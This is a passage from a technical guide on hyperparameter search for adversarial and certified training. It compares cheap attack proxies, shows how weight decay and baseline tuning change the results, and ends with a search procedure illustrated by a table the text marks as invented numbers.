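| PGD, 10 steps | Above 95% on ImageNet, above 80% elsewhere | 28%, 47% |

The FGSM correlation on SVHN was about 70% at a radius of 4/255 and lower at 8/255. Mendes and colleagues point to catastrophic overfitting as the cause. This is a serious problem when searching over the radius, because FGSM would fail as a proxy at the large radii where the user needs to know whether PGD training still works. Five-step PGD is safer for this search.

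They then added the number of PGD steps to taKG, a search algorithm that chooses both the next configuration and how much compute to spend testing it. taKG could already shorten a trial by training for fewer epochs. When it could also use fewer attack steps, it found an equally good configuration 2.1 times as fast on SVHN and 1.3 times as fast on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 it took 22 hours instead of 32. Reducing only the attack steps worked less well than reducing only the epochs. The search minimised the average of clean and adversarial error, weighting them equally. A user who can accept only a limited loss of accuracy would need a different target.

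A high correlation over a whole grid may show only that the proxy separates bad settings from good ones, not that it ranks the good ones correctly. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* compares 80 combinations of pretrained network and loss, and finds that linear probing, which trains only the last layer, is the better of two low-compute ways to predict the results of full fine-tuning. Yet the three combinations that ranked highest under linear probing came 37th, 25th and 26th after full fine-tuning. All three started from adversarially pretrained networks, which have an advantage when only the last layer is trained. A proxy is therefore useful for discarding poor candidates, but the final choice needs full runs.

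Sometimes the faster attack is good enough for training the final model too. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) applies adversarial training to world models, networks that predict the results of actions so that a planner can choose between them. On a maze task, FGSM and three-step PGD training both gave a 94% planning success rate, but an epoch took 120 minutes with FGSM and 201 with PGD. The training was meant to improve planning, so the result doesn't show that FGSM protects as well as PGD against a deliberate attack.

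### Smaller models as proxies

A user can tune ordinary settings on a small model and carry the values over to a large one. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) gives rules for adjusting settings such as the learning rate as a network becomes wider or deeper. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) studies how the best settings change with model size in DPO, which trains chat models on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. It also compares search methods at equal training time by replaying logged runs instead of training new models for each comparison.

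These papers do not cover the perturbation radius or the weight on a robust loss. The closest is *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* (2026), which reports promising early results on transferring a radius across model sizes. But that radius limits the network's weights, not the adversary's perturbations, and the paper leaves both a proof and the application to adversarial robustness for future work. Anyone who tunes ε on a small model should therefore test at least one smaller and one larger value on the full-sized model.

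### Weight decay can matter as much as the method

Even a thorough search over ε and λ can mislead if the ordinary settings are poor. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, examined the settings in dozens of papers and found them highly inconsistent, even for the same architecture. Weight decay, for example, was 0.0001, 0.0002 or 0.0005. They then trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 with different values:

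| Weight decay | Plain adversarial training: clean, PGD, AutoAttack | TRADES: clean, PGD, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.9%, 49.5%, 46.4% | Not tested |
| 0.0002 | 86.1%, 52.1%, 48.7% | 84.5%, 54.6%, 50.9% |
| 0.0005 | 86.1%, 56.6%, 52.2% | 84.0%, 57.4%, 53.8% |

For plain adversarial training, raising the weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 added 7.2 points of PGD accuracy and 5.8 points of AutoAttack accuracy. Clean accuracy hardly changed, so a user who tuned weight decay on clean images would see no reason to prefer the higher value.

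The choice of weight decay can also reverse a comparison between methods. Against AutoAttack, TRADES scores 2.2 points higher than plain adversarial training when both use a weight decay of 0.0002, and 1.6 points higher when both use 0.0005. But if TRADES keeps its original value of 0.0002 while plain training uses 0.0005, plain training scores 1.3 points higher.

Other routine choices had effects of similar size. Raising the batch size from 128 to 512 lowered the wide network's PGD accuracy from 56.6% to 50.2%, but raising the learning rate in proportion brought it back up to 55.5%. On a ResNet-18, replacing the usual SGD optimiser with AdamW lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 48.5% to 42.4%. Pang and colleagues recommend SGD with momentum, a batch size of 128 and a weight decay of 0.0005 as a starting point for CIFAR-10, but caution that these values may not suit other datasets.

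### Claimed gains shrink when the baselines get equal tuning

Researchers have little reason to tune competing methods as carefully as their own. The problem is worse in certified training because proving robustness takes so much computation that many papers quote older results instead of repeating the experiments. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) retrained the main methods in one library and tuned each of them. The table compares interval bound propagation (IBP), the oldest of these methods, with one of the strongest newer methods. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the network's classification is correct and provably robust.

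| Data and radius | IBP: published, retuned | Newer method: published, retuned | Newer method's lead: published, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.10%, 93.80% | TAPS: 93.62%, 93.95% | 0.52, 0.15 points |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.97%, 35.28% | MTL-IBP: 35.44%, 35.41% | 0.47, 0.13 points |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 52.85%, 55.99% | MTL-IBP: 63.24%, 64.41% | 10.39, 8.42 points |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 17.87%, 19.82% | MTL-IBP: 26.09%, 27.73% | 8.22, 7.91 points |

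The newer method loses most of its lead at the two larger radii. Over three seeds on MNIST, IBP averaged 93.82% and TAPS 93.90%, each with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points, so the remaining difference could be chance. The newer method keeps a large lead at the two smaller radii. Tuning accounts for only part of the improvement, because Mao and colleagues also corrected errors in how earlier code handled batch normalisation and used the same verifier for every method.

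"Equal tuning" can mean an equal number of trials or equal computation. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* gave every configuration 140 minutes of search, on the grounds that real users have limited computing power. Slow networks therefore get fewer trials, so a network may score low only because it was slow to tune. An equal number of trials would avoid that problem but hide how much more computation the slow networks need. The whole project used about seven GPU-years. The final results took one, and the rest went to prototypes, ablations and early results, which published training times usually leave out.

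Even the CTBENCH baselines had room to improve. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) gave each method 300 trials per dataset and radius to search for its Pareto front, the set of configurations where neither clean nor certified accuracy can improve without lowering the other.

Results for CROWN-IBP, a method from 2020, show how evaluating a single configuration can mislead. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, its published clean and certified accuracies were 71.5% and 54.0%. The CTBENCH version had lower clean accuracy, at 67.6%, but higher certified accuracy, at 57.1%. Kaulen and colleagues then found a configuration that beat both on each measure, with 76.3% clean and 60.9% certified accuracy. Both earlier results were therefore below the method's actual trade-off curve and were a poor guide to what it could achieve.

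The best method can also depend on where along the curve the methods are compared. On Tiny ImageNet, SABR did best where clean accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP did best where certified accuracy was high. A paper that reports one point for each could make either method look better, depending on which points it chose. Comparing whole curves avoids this problem, as does comparing robust accuracy at the same clean accuracy.

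Kaulen and colleagues reduced computation by using quick, incomplete proofs during the search and running a full verifier only on the final candidates. Reducing the verifier's time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image left the CIFAR-10 fronts unchanged and cut verification time for MTL-IBP at 2/255 from 1,311 hours to 208. Reducing the number of trials did more harm. Results were often good after 50 trials in each of the three runs, but they kept improving up to 100.

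### Tuning on the test set and trusting a weak attack

Kaulen and colleagues tuned on the test set, as is common in certified training, to keep their main experiments comparable. They also measured the effect of this choice by repeating the CIFAR-10 search with a fifth of the training images held out for validation. The resulting fronts were worse everywhere at 2/255 and almost everywhere at 8/255. Holding out images also leaves fewer for training, which could explain part of the difference.

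Tuning on the test set inflates results because the best score in a search is partly luck. Suppose 50 settings all have a true robust accuracy of 50% and the user tests each on 1,000 images. Each measurement has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 50 scores would average about 53.6%. In practice the settings share the same test images, so their errors are similar and the inflation is smaller. Testing the chosen setting once on new images removes this bias.

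Testing with a weak attack can overestimate robustness, and testing on new images doesn't correct that error. For example, some methods try to preserve clean accuracy by stopping the training attack early. When Pang and colleagues tested one of them on a ResNet-18, clean accuracy rose from 82.5% to 86.6%. Accuracy against ten-step PGD fell only from 53.6% to 53.2%, but accuracy against AutoAttack, which is stronger, fell from 48.5% to 46.0%. The error can be much larger, as with TRADES at low penalty weights.

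### A search procedure

These results suggest the following order of work:

1. Fix the test threat and the accuracy budget. For an image classifier, the threat consists of a norm, a test radius and a set of attacks. For a chat model, it is a set of text attacks, and the budget should also limit refusals of harmless requests.
2. Choose the units of the training radius, such as a fraction of the typical length for embeddings or activations.
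3. Set the weight decay, learning rate and batch size using robust accuracy at a conventional radius and weight. Then keep them fixed.
4. Tune the radius with the weight at its default, and keep the most robust radius that meets the budget.
5. Test larger and smaller weights at that radius. If a very different weight wins, try the neighbouring radii again, because the two settings interact.
6. Repeat the best few candidates with new seeds and choose between them on held-out data, with an attack stronger than the one used in training. Run the test set once, at the end.

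Developers need to decide which attack they want to defend against before they start the search, because a setting that helps against one attack can hurt against another. Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, studied how ordinary training settings affect two kinds of attack. In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares adversarial examples on a substitute model. In a query attack, the attacker repeatedly submits inputs to the real model and observes its answers. Lowering the learning rate improved robustness to transfer attacks by up to 64%, while raising it improved robustness to query attacks by up to 28%.

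The example below illustrates the procedure with **invented numbers**. The test radius is 8/255, and an ordinary network has 94% clean accuracy. Networks A to D come from the radius search at λ = 6, and E to G from testing other values of λ at radius 8/255.

| Network (invented) | Training radius | λ | Clean accuracy | Ten-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4/255 | 6 | 89% | 44% | 41% |
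| B | 6/255 | 6 | 86% | 49% | 46% |
| C | 8/255 | 6 | 82% | 53% | 49% |
| D | 10/255 | 6 | 77% | 53% | 48% |
| E | 8/255 | 3 | 85% | 52% | 47% |
| F | 8/255 | 1 | 88% | 54% | 38% |
| G | 8/255 | 12 | 79% | 53% | 50% |

If the user can give up at most 6 points of clean accuracy, only A and F qualify, and A is more robust against AutoAttack. The choice becomes B at a limit of 8 points, E at 10, C at 12, and G at 15. A user who looked only at PGD accuracy would choose F at all of these limits, although it is the least robust network in the table.

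The search took seven runs, compared with 16 for a full grid of four radii and four weights, but this saving has a drawback when the budget is tight. With a budget of 6 points, the radius search would leave only A, so the user should test other weights at 4/255 instead of 8/255, since one of those networks might beat A.

Several of these choices depend on a difference of one percentage point in AutoAttack accuracy. With 1,000 held-out images, that is less than the standard error of each measurement, so the user needs more images and more seeds before trusting the ranking. If C and G still can't be distinguished, C is the better choice because its clean accuracy is three points higher.
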